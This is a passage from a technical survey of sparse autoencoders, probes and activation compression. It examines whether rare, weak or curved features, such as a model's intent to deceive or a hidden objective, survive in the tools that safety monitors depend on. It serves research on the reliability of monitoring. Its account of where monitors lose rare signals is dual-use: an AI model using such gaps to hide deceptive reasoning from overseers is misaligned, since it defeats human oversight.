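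What matters in this model is a feature's rank. A feature that occurs on one token in a million gets a latent as long as fewer than N features are more common. (If features differed in strength, the ranking would depend mostly on their variance, as it does in PCA.)

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for common features in trained SAEs, but much worse recovery than the model predicts. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with prevalences spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 6% down to about three in a million. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. All four types of SAE reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each example, recovered 43%. The features that each type recovered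 were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

If the TopK SAE had recovered exactly the most frequent 43% of features, the rarest feature it recovered would have had a prevalence of about one in 1,100. The remaining 57% of features account for only about 1.4% of all feature occurrences, so missing them adds little to the average error.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same three types also failed when every feature had a prevalence of 0.6%. In that test, only 3 of the 3,200 features closely matched a latent in the BatchTopK SAE, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The three failing types still had an FVE of about 0.67. Since the features were equally common and equally strong on average, the reconstructions kept about two-thirds of the features' variance, even though almost no latent matched a feature. So a missing latent doesn't show that the reconstruction has lost the feature.

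### Curved features can take latents from rare ones

Michaud and colleagues were mainly interested in features that form manifolds, such as the loop of months in section 1. One latent can't reconstruct a loop, and each additional latent might improve the reconstruction a little. Suppose that the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents, and that prevalence falls with rank as i^(−(1+α)). One more latent for feature i then saves about

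β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β)).

At the best allocation, this saving is the same for every feature that has latents, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1, and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. The most common feature therefore keeps a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes. The SAE stops finding features at the rank where nᵢ falls to about 1, so the number of features it finds grows only as

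N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, and an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, and curved features do little to reduce it.

A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which the most common feature was a manifold with a small β, and every other feature needed just one latent. With α = 0.5 and 100 million latents, the SAE found only about 3 million features. One can check this figure by comparing how much each latent reduces the loss. If the manifold's relative prevalence is 1, the last of its n latents reduces the loss by βn^(−(1+β)), while a latent for the feature of rank i reduces it by i^(−1.5). For β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, the two are equal at a rank of about 3 million.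 The rarest feature found is nearly 200 times as common as the rarest one the SAE would have found if the manifold had needed only one latent.

To test whether trained SAEs behave like this, Michaud and colleagues trained them on single manifolds. On a circle, each latent became active on an arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss. The loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was roughly 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions.

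The result changed when points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and say it is probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice. A manifold in a few dimensions would then use only a handful of latents, although common features would still get latents before rare ones.

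They leave open which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows the real α or β. To estimate α roughly, they measured how often latents are active in two public SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. This frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the power is −(1+α), which would make α negative and the problem harmless. They also doubt that latents match features one to one, which both readings assume. They found few latents with nearly identical directions in these SAEs, whereas an SAE that used many latents for one small manifold should have many such latents.

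### How an SAE represents a manifold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish global and local ways of representing a manifold. In a global representation, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the manifold, and the whole group is active at every point, like a set of coordinate axes. In a local one, different latents cover different regions. They call the local case shattering if the sets of active latents hardly overlap between regions, and dilution if the sets overlap a lot but no small group covers the whole manifold.

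Researchers built a benchmark of 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, embedded them in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sparse mixtures of them. The SAEs came closest to the global solution when about four latents were active at a time. The manifolds shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were. The researchers also found dilution in SAEs trained on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. For example, some latents for calendar years responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

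If a curved feature occurs on one token in 10,000 and an SAE splits it among 20 latents that cover separate regions, each latent is active on only about one token in 200,000. Each latent then has fewer training examples, and an auditor who finds one sees only a fragment of the concept. A probe on the reconstruction is less affected because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads that geometry over many latents.

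One remedy is to replace single latents with groups. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes codecs that limit the number of active blocks, where each block is a set of directions spanning a small subspace. On synthetic mixtures of manifolds, these codecs recovered shapes that a standard SAE broke up. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely made effective use of more than four. Blocks might stop common manifolds from using up many latents. But training still minimises average reconstruction error, so a rare block would have the same disadvantage as a rare latent.

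An SAE can also miss a feature, even a common one, because of the feature's shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the design of each type of SAE includes an assumption about the geometry of concepts. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match only a concept that such a boundary separates from everything else. TopK SAEs can separate concepts by angle, but their design assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents. On both synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions. A new design, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and for concepts of different dimensions, found concepts that the others had missed. Hindupur and colleagues cite refusal, hypothetical narrative and role-playing as evidence that safety-relevant features can have several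 dimensions.

### A benchmark with 16,384 planted features

The most detailed results on rare features come from the benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 of them are active on each example. Prevalence ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005, or one in 2,000, for the rarest. Some features tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

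Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and leave out the other 12,288, as the allocation model predicts.

They score each latent on how well it detects the feature it matches best, using F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall. A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the original activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Many of the SAEs' mistakes therefore involve features that a probe can detect almost perfectly from the same activations.

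Reconstruction error was a poor guide to which SAE had the best latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train their first few latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest, had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the lowest reconstruction error but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the feature directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their latents matched the planted features less well.

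### Why rare features train slowly, and a correction

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE must leave most features without a latent. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead trained codecs with 16,384 latents on the benchmark, one for each feature. If a feature is still missing, the cause is a failure of training rather than a shortage of latents.

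Training adjusts a latent's direction by following the gradient of the average loss. Suppose the direction differs from the true one by an error δ. Only examples in which the latent is active contribute to the gradient. If these make up a share p of the data, the average gradient is pδ. With learning rate η, the error after training for a time t is

δ(t) = δ(0) e^(−ηpt).

Halving how often a feature occurs therefore doubles the time it takes to learn its direction equally well. In the benchmark, the rarest feature would take 800 times as long as the most common one.

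Most SAE developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, but this helps only partly. In a simplified analysis, Vafaii and colleagues show that the slowest direction still takes longer to learn than the fastest by a factor of at least the square root of the ratio of their prevalences, which is about 28 in the benchmark.

Their correction uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predictions rather than its weights. The correction multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents are active, alone and together. For an isolated feature, the matrix is p, so the correction divides pδ by p and the error shrinks as e^(−ηt), whatever the prevalence. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the same holds for all directions at once if the codes stay fixed during the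 update and the model's expected activation rates match the actual ones.

The correction makes training faster, but it doesn't change which solution has the lowest loss. If an SAE has too few latents for all the features, the lowest-loss solution still assigns them to the common ones. The proof also assumes that a latent already responds to the feature, so it doesn't explain how a latent would start responding to it. And if a feature doesn't occur in a batch, there is no gradient for that feature to correct.

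Vafaii and colleagues built the correction into a codec called BeFOND and measured how well it and several alternatives detected the planted features. In the table, "retuned" means they changed the training recipe, mainly to bring unused latents back into use. Each retuned score comes from a single training run, while each of the others is an average of three runs.

| Codec | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Unused latents (of 16,384) |
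|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0 |

With the original recipes, three popular types of SAE detected the rarest features badly, but much of this was avoidable. Half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were never active. The retuned recipe periodically redirected inactive latents toward whatever the SAE was failing to reconstruct, and it nearly quadrupled the JumpReLU SAE's score on the rarest quarter of features. Matching Pursuit and the retuned Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on the rarest quarter than on all features together. So at these prevalences,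 rarity alone doesn't prevent a feature from getting a good latent.

We can't attribute BeFOND's score to the gradient correction alone, because BeFOND also differs from a standard SAE in how it works out which latents are active. A standard SAE computes most latents directly from one weighted sum each. BeFOND adjusts all its latents repeatedly, so that a latent becomes less active if others already explain the same evidence. The mean-field codec in the table also adjusts its latents repeatedly but trains its directions with Adam, and it scored 0.726 on the rarest quarter. The repeated adjustment therefore probably accounts for a good part of BeFOND's advantage over the SAEs with their original recipes.

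Vafaii and colleagues also compared BeFOND with two versions that used ordinary gradients, tuning each separately. BeFOND scored 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates, higher than either version scored after 100,000.

A simpler experiment in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) isolates the effect better. It applied a similar correction to a TopK SAE, changing only the decoder updates. The average cosine similarity between planted directions and their matched latents rose from 0.167 to 0.480, and the share of latents that were ever active rose from 21.8% to 62.3%. FVE rose much less, from 0.535 to 0.622. The similarity is averaged over all matched features, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rare ones.

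### How far planted features resemble real ones

The rarest feature in the benchmark is still fairly common by the standards of safety monitoring. In the 200 million training examples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, a feature that occurs once in 2,000 examples appears about 100,000 times, while one that occurs on one token in a million would appear about 200 times. Korznikov and colleagues planted much rarer features, down to about one in 300,000, and their SAEs recovered almost none of the rare ones. They didn't test the retuned recipes or the gradient correction, so it is unclear how much these would help with such rare features.

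The real distribution of prevalences also matters, because an SAE with a limited number of latents represents some features at the expense of others. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how quickly their prevalence falls with rank. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the amount of overlap realistically. They estimate that their directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have three times as many dimensions. By the same measure, random directions like those of Korznikov and colleagues would overlap more than twice as much, which may be one reason their SAEs did so badly.

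In both datasets, each feature has a single fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails when features exactly match its design assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail on features that are curved or change direction with context. The manifold experiments include curved features, but they vary the shape of the manifolds and the number of active latents, not how rare a manifold is.

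Safety concepts might also differ from the planted features in strength and in how they relate to other features. The rarest features in the benchmark are almost as strong as the most common ones, with an average strength of 4 compared with 5. An intent to deceive could be much weaker, and so harder for an SAE to find. A model might also represent deception as a combination of common features, such as one for believing that a statement is false and another for asserting it. An SAE could then preserve the information in latents learned from ordinary text, even if its training data contained no examples of deception, but an auditor who looked for a single deception latent wouldn't find one.

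## Truncated and quantized activations tested with probes

Researchers have no list of the features in real activations, as they do when they plant the features themselves, so they study the effects of compression less directly. Some estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy. Others delete most of the directions, or most of the bits, and test whether a probe can still detect a specific property. So far, they have tested only properties that were common in their data.

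### Estimating the dimension

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension rely on distances between neighbours. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator measures the distance from each activation in a sample to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. Suppose the activations lie on a d-dimensional surface and are about equally dense out to r₂. The volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d, so for any x ≥ 1, the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x with probability x^(−d). This is also the probability that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x.

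On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In 20 dimensions this happens for about one point in a million, because nearly all of the volume is close to the outer edge. The natural logarithm of μ averages 1/d, which gives the estimate from n points:

d ≈ n / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μₙ).

Mabrok applied this method to about 1,800 activations per layer from six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models processing Wikipedia text. The estimate peaked in the middle layers at between 19.2 and 22.1 dimensions, although the vectors ranged in length from 768 to 2,048. A related method that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23 to 30. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall across the layers of 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions.

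These numbers are very weak evidence about rare features. If a feature occurs on one token in 10,000, a sample of 1,800 independent tokens has an 84% chance of not containing it. Even if the sample contains some unusual points, each contributes only one term to the sum. If 18 of the 1,800 activations lay on a separate 200-dimensional surface and the rest on a 20-dimensional one, the estimate would rise only from 20.0 to 20.2.

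A feature that is either present or absent may not add to the dimension, even if it is common. If it shifts the activation by a fixed vector, the activations form two copies of the same surface, offset by that vector. With enough points on each copy, a token's nearest neighbours are on its own copy, at the same distances as they would be without the feature. The estimate would still be 20, but a codec that stored only the position on the surface would lose the information about whether the feature was present.

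Joshi and colleagues assume that all the activations come from a single manifold, and leave methods for several manifolds to future work. *Less is More* (2025) applies the two-nearest-neighbour estimator separately to the neighbourhood of each token. In RoBERTa, an older language model, this local dimension varied widely from token to token. Fine-tuning the model on a set of dialogues clearly lowered the average local dimension for similar dialogues but hardly changed it for Wikipedia or Reddit text. A dimension measured on web pages may therefore be a poor estimate of the dimension for the transcripts that a safety monitor processes.

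Local estimates also miss rare features. Each neighbourhood in that experiment contained 128 tokens from a sample of 60,000. A feature present in one in 10,000 tokens would occur about six times in the whole sample, so even the neighbourhood of a token with the feature would consist almost entirely of tokens without it.

### What the top directions leave out

GPT-2's activations had an estimated dimension of about 19, but compressing them to 19 linear directions would seriously damage the model. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that 2 of the 768 directions held 90% of the variance. Keeping 8 directions, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. With 64 directions and about 99%, perplexity was still 524.

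Curvature could explain some of the gap, since a curved 19-dimensional surface can bend through many more dimensions. But low-variance directions also affect the model's output. When the experimenter added a little noise along one principal direction at a time, always of the same size relative to the activation, the predictions changed by about the same amount for all 768 directions, from the one with the most variance to those with almost none.

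In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the paper compared the 128 highest-variance directions in a middle layer to the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 would overlap by about 3%, so variance was almost no help in finding the predictive directions.

The perplexity figures probably overstate how much information the projection removes. It was applied to blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2, and the same paper shows that changing the output of early blocks gives later blocks inputs unlike those they were trained on, and that the resulting errors accumulate. A probe trained on the projected activations doesn't face this mismatch, so it could still work where the model fails.

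### Probes on a few principal components

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from real requests for information. They used two datasets of social media posts and two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Before training, they projected the activations, which have thousands of coordinates, onto 64 principal components. For a difference-in-means probe, which scores each activation along the line between the two class averages, the projection changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point at every layer.

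This is the most favourable probe result for truncation, but the test was easy. Rhetorical questions made up 47% of one dataset and 63% of the other, and Yao and colleagues fitted a separate PCA to each. As with the truth datasets in section 1, the difference between such balanced classes accounts for far more of the variance than it would in general text, so a PCA fitted to general text might have dropped that difference.

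In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only a few principal components lost information their probes needed. They gave models a small tree diagram with shuffled labels and asked for the shortest path between two nodes. They then trained probes on the activations at each node in the answer to estimate the node's depth in the tree and its distance from other nodes. Ten principal components held about 90% of the variance in most layers, but using 50 instead of 10 improved the probes substantially. Much of the information about the tree was therefore in the last 10% of the variance.

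Dawes and colleagues still preferred ten components, because deleting the directions that probes found among ten changed the model's output much more than deleting those found among 50. They take this to mean that the additional components carry information about the tree that the model uses less. How much the model uses the information matters for understanding how it solves the task, but a monitor can use any reliable signal, whether or not the model does.

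In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the share of activation variance along the truth direction varied widely between tasks. The activations came from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, and half of the statements in every task were true. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance for statements that a city is in a certain country, and 29% for pairs of such statements joined by "and". It accounted for only about 1% when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country, and 0.5% for arithmetic with three operations.

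If the truth direction were a principal component, these percentages would limit how many components PCA would need to keep it. At most 1/v components can each hold at least a share v of the variance, so the direction would be among the top 3 for the paired statements but could rank as low as 204th for the hardest arithmetic. The paper didn't test truncated activations, and in the hardest tasks true and false statements were barely separable even in the full activations. But for arithmetic with a single operation, the probe worked well although its direction held only 1% of the variance.

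### Why some probes lose more than others

These differences depend partly on variance, but more on how much information the probe has to recover. Whether a question is rhetorical is a yes-or-no property, which one direction can represent. Representing the distances between many nodes in a tree takes several directions, some of which probably have little variance. Predicting the next token uses almost everything in the activation, so truncation hurts it most.

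The type of probe also matters. Let δ be the distance between the averages of the two classes along some principal component, and λ the variance within each class along it. A difference-in-means probe gives the component a weight of δ. If both classes are normally distributed with the same variances, the best linear probe gives it a weight of δ/λ, and the component adds

δ²/λ

to the squared separation of the classes, measured in standard deviations of the probe's score. A component with little variance can therefore be very useful, because there is little noise along it.

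In an example with two components, the first has δ = 1 and λ = 1, so it adds 1, and the second has δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, so it adds 10. PCA would drop the second component before the first, and the AUROC of the best linear probe would then fall from 0.99 to 0.76. A difference-in-means probe has an AUROC of 0.76 with or without the second component, because it hardly uses that component.

Yao and colleagues compared truncated and full activations only for the difference-in-means probe. Their trained probes reached AUROCs of up to about 0.9 with 64 components, so a good deal of information remained, but these probes might have done better with all of the components. The finding that truncation lowers performance by less than a point therefore applies to the kind of probe least likely to be affected by the loss of information.

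### Storing the activations of a whole layer

*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) is the broadest comparison of codecs. It covers thirteen ways of storing activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 and a few of the same methods at two layers of Pythia-1.4B. Yeung mainly wanted to know whether compressed activations are good enough for training SAEs, so the experiments follow thousands of SAE latents, whereas the studies above followed one property at a time.

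In the first test, Yeung trained an SAE on the original activations, froze it, and ran it on compressed ones. A latent counted as preserved if its values on the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. In the second test, Yeung trained a new SAE from scratch on the compressed activations. An original latent counted as preserved if its correlation with some latent in the new SAE was above 0.9 when both SAEs processed the same uncompressed text. These tests correspond to the frozen and refitted probes of section 1.

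Retraining was extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. Training twice on identical data with the same random seed reproduced every latent. Rounding the data from 32 to 16 bits left 60.6% of latents, and changing one value in a million by the smallest possible step left only 70.5%. A change that small slightly alters the course of training, so the SAE learns a different set of latents, but it can't have removed a feature from the data. Most of the missing latents had shifted rather than vanished, since loosening the correlation threshold to 0.7 raised the 70.5% to 89.8%.

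A raw survival rate is therefore hard to interpret, so Yeung compares each one with a reseeding floor, the share of latents that reappear when the data stay the same and only the random seed changes. On GPT-2 the floor was 23.0%. A codec that scores above the floor disturbs the latents less than changing the seed, which every SAE developer has to choose arbitrarily.

The table gives the main results for GPT-2. The 774 seed-stable latents are those that also appeared in the SAEs trained from two other seeds. They are the fairest test of a codec because ordinary training finds them reliably. The uncompressed activations take 3,072 bytes per token.

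| Storage | Bytes per token | Survive retraining | Seed-stable latents that survive | Preserved for a frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,536 | 60.6% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 772 | 53.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 388 | 37.7% | 88.8% | 100% |
| 4-bit, plain | 388 | 15.6% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| PCA, 256 components | 512 | 7.8% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
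| Random projection, 256 dimensions | 512 | 2.8% | 16.3% | 4.6% |
| Original data, new seed | 3,072 | 23.0% | (by definition) | (not applicable) |

Rounding did much better than removing directions. PCA with 256 components used about a third more space than the 4-bit formats but preserved far less than the better one. It did worse in the retraining test than even plain 4-bit rounding, although its reconstructions were closer to the originals, so reconstruction error was again a poor guide to what the codec had lost.

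The two 4-bit formats take up the same space, and the difference between them comes from a few coordinates with very large values. Plain rounding uses one scale for the whole vector, set by its largest coordinate. If that coordinate is 100, the grid points are about 14 apart, and every coordinate between −7 and 7 becomes 0. Standardizing first subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives all coordinates a similar range. This alone raised survival to 38.0% on average over three seeds. The random rotation that followed made no detectable difference.

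Yeung also reports the fraction of variance unexplained (one minus the FVE), but this measures the retrained SAEs, not the codecs. It is almost the same for 16-bit storage (0.1355) and standardized 4-bit storage (0.1359), while the share of surviving latents falls from 60.6% to 37.7%. The PCA figure, 0.364, combines what PCA removed with what the SAE failed to learn, so it doesn't give the FVE of PCA itself.

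The frozen test may understate what a probe could still detect. These SAEs keep only the 32 largest latents on each token, so a latent can switch off because another has overtaken it, even if its own value has barely changed. A linear probe's output doesn't depend on other probes. Among the latents that plain 4-bit rounding degraded, tokens on which the latent was active in only one version, original or compressed, accounted for a median of 84% of the squared error. For PCA, the figure was 46%.

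The codecs ranked in the same order on Pythia, where Yeung tested neither PCA nor random projection, but the percentages differed. The percentages also depended on the amount of training. With ten times as much, the reseeding floor on GPT-2 rose to 42.3%, and standardized 4-bit storage was only slightly above it at 46.3%. With JumpReLU SAEs, every reasonable format came within a few points of the floor. Plain 4-bit rounding failed in all of these comparisons, but the size of one good format's advantage over another varied.

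### Probes that stay accurate but change direction

Yeung also trained linear probes on original and compressed activations for two standard tasks, telling positive from negative film reviews and sorting news articles by topic. Storing standardized and rotated activations in 4 bits changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points or less and kept the probes' weights pointing in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.97. Plain 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on both tasks.

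PCA with 256 components lowered probe accuracy by 0.5 points on the reviews, which is within the variation between probes trained on different samples of the uncompressed data, and by 1.6 points on the news articles, which is well outside it. The directions of probes trained on the compressed data had cosine similarities of 0.50 and 0.55 with those of the original probes, compared with an average of about 0.8 between probes trained on different samples of the uncompressed data.

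The difference probably arose because the original probes had a large part of their weight on directions that PCA removed. PCA kept a third of GPT-2's 768 directions. If the original probe's weights had been spread evenly over all 768, keeping only that third would give a cosine similarity of √(1/3), or 0.58, which is close to the measured values. Losing the other directions changed few decisions because ordinary reviews and articles hardly vary along them.

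On the same two tasks, Yeung found that difference-in-means directions kept a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the originals after PCA, as the calculation with δ and λ predicts. The same codec thus looks harmless when judged by the difference in means but destructive when judged by the weights of a trained probe.

The removed weights could matter more for a rare feature than the accuracy suggests. If an unusual input moved the activation far along one of the removed directions, only the old probe's score would change. Some of those weights may be only noise from training, and removing them would lose nothing. We can't distinguish these possibilities by testing on ordinary examples.

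Accuracy can also miss changes in which examples a probe ranks highest, and a monitor with a strict threshold depends on those examples. Yao and colleagues compared difference-in-means probes with trained probes on the same data. Only about 40% of the examples that one probe ranked in the most rhetorical fifth were also in the other probe's top fifth. On the Reddit data, the two kinds of probe had similar AUROCs. Yeung didn't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much compression changes which examples a monitor ranks highest.

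### The rare latents that nobody counted

All of Yeung's survival rates leave out latents that were active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, because their correlations were too unstable to measure. This excludes about 60% of the SAE's 12,288 latents, including any that were never active. The cutoff isn't very low for this SAE. Since 32 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on about 0.26% of tokens.

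A latent at the cutoff would be active about 500 times in the 500,000 tokens that Yeung used for matching. One with a prevalence of one in 10,000 would be active about 50 times, and one with a prevalence of one in a million would probably not appear. The experiments therefore can't show whether any of these codecs preserves features as rare as a hidden objective is likely to be.

Among latents active on more than 2% of tokens, 47.5% reappeared when the SAE was retrained with a different seed, compared with 23.1% of all latents active on more than 0.1%. With standardized and rotated 4-bit storage, about 54% of the first group and 38% of the second survived. Less common latents were therefore less reproducible with or without compression. If the trend continues below the 0.1% cutoff, an investigator who trains a new SAE couldn't count on finding a given rare latent even in the original data.

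A better argument for frozen probes on quantized activations is that standardized 4-bit storage learns only an average and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and a rare feature barely affects either. The grid is scaled to each token's own values, so it widens to fit an unusually large value, which could fall outside the fixed grid in section 2. In that section's example, if the coordinates are roughly normal and the feature is spread over many of them, 4-bit rounding would shift the probe's score by about 0.02, while changing a decision would take a shift of 1.5. This calculation doesn't depend on how rare the feature is, so even a rare feature should survive, but Yeung's experiments don't test that.

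PCA, by contrast, damaged most latents above the cutoff, and by the argument in section 2 it should damage rarer latents of the same strength more.

Quantization might also help rare features by making room for activations from more text. Yeung could store 79 million activations at 4 bits in the space of 20 million at 16 bits. SAEs trained on the two archives matched a reference SAE equally well, but that comparison again counted only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which are plentiful in both archives. For a feature that occurs on one token in ten million, the larger archive would reduce the chance of absence from 14%, as calculated in section 1, to 0.04%.

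### When the model's weights are compressed

Companies often compress the model itself by storing its weights in fewer bits. This changes the activations too, so a probe or SAE developed on the original model may not work on the compressed one. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits and ran a frozen SAE on the resulting activations. As in Yeung's frozen test, a latent counted as surviving if its values before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9.

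With 7-bit weights, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of its latents fell below the threshold. At 6 bits, only 51.3% of latents survived, while perplexity rose by 4.0% or fell by 3.5%, depending on how much preceding text the model could use in the evaluation. Someone who checked only perplexity could conclude that 6-bit weights had improved the model, even though nearly half of its latents no longer closely matched their old behaviour. None of these latents had a correlation below 0.5, so they had become less precise rather than useless. At 4 bits, more than half of the latents had correlations below 0.5.

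A latent's strength was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of latents in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rounding the weights disturbs every activation, and a strong signal stands out above the disturbance.

After accounting for strength, Duan found that less frequently active latents survived somewhat better, and cites a study of pruning, which sets some weights to zero, that found the same. This fits section 2's point about codecs that ignore the data, since simple rounding of weights doesn't use any data either. However, Duan excluded latents active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, so "rare" here means rare among fairly common latents.

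An older result from image classification is more worrying. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained many copies of the same classifiers, with and without pruning. Pruning hardly changed overall accuracy, but the damage was concentrated in a small share of images and classes. They counted an image as affected if the most common prediction among the pruned copies differed from the most common prediction among the unpruned copies. Many of these images were atypical or hard even for people to classify.

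The two findings are compatible if a feature's survival depends on how strongly it is represented. A classifier may recognise an atypical image only by a narrow margin because it was trained on few similar examples, so a small disturbance is enough to change its output. A latent that is seldom active but peaks at a high value has a wide margin. An intent to deceive could resemble either. If the model represents it strongly whenever it occurs, rounding the weights should do it little harm, but if the signal is rare and weak, it could disappear without visibly changing average performance.

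## Learned nonlinear bottlenecks

PCA damaged most SAE latents in Yeung's tests. It can only project activations onto a flat subspace, while a nonlinear autoencoder can follow a curved one. If activations lie near a manifold of about 20 dimensions, as Mabrok's estimates suggest, a nonlinear autoencoder should be able to find it. Researchers have trained several nonlinear codecs on language model activations, but none of these researchers set out to test what happens to rare features.

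### How a bottleneck autoencoder learns

The encoder passes the activation through narrower and narrower layers until only a few numbers remain, and the decoder expands these back to the original length. Between layers, both apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower the mean squared error of the reconstruction. The nonlinear functions allow the decoder's outputs to form a curved surface, whereas the best possible codec without them would keep the same directions as PCA.

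Suppose ordinary activations are spread evenly around a circle. One principal component captures half of their variance. A nonlinear codec can store the angle as a single number and convert it back into a point on the circle, so its FVE is close to 1. Now suppose a rare feature moves an activation perpendicular to the circle's plane. The angle stays the same, so the nonlinear codec loses the feature even though its FVE is much higher than that of one principal component.

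For a given encoder, the decoder with the lowest squared error returns the average of all training activations that share a code. Suppose the feature lifts one activation in 10,000 by 3 units, equally often at every angle. If activations with and without the feature share codes, this average lies only 0.0003 above the plane. If the encoder instead gives separate codes to activations with the feature, as in section 2, the decoder can restore all 3 units. How much of the lift the decoder restores therefore depends on how common the feature is among activations with the same code.

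Theory doesn't yet predict which of these solutions training will find. *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (2026) calls understanding nonlinear bottleneck autoencoders a central open problem, and focuses on shallow networks whose code is a single number.

### From 4,096 numbers to two

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) trained an extreme example, an autoencoder that compresses activations from the open model Llama 3.1 8B from 4,096 numbers to 2. The encoder has ten layers, each about 43% as wide as the one before. They trained it on about 5.4 million activations, taken at 64 points along the residual stream for the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

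To see how activations change through the model, they averaged the two numbers over 1,000 test passages. The averages traced a path that curved in the early layers, then straightened, with larger changes from one layer to the next. The codec also explained more of the variance in later layers than in early ones.

A plot of this path doesn't show whether the code kept any particular feature, because the average over 1,000 passages could look the same either way. A single codec also handled all 64 points, so it may have reduced much of its error just by recording each activation's layer and magnitude.

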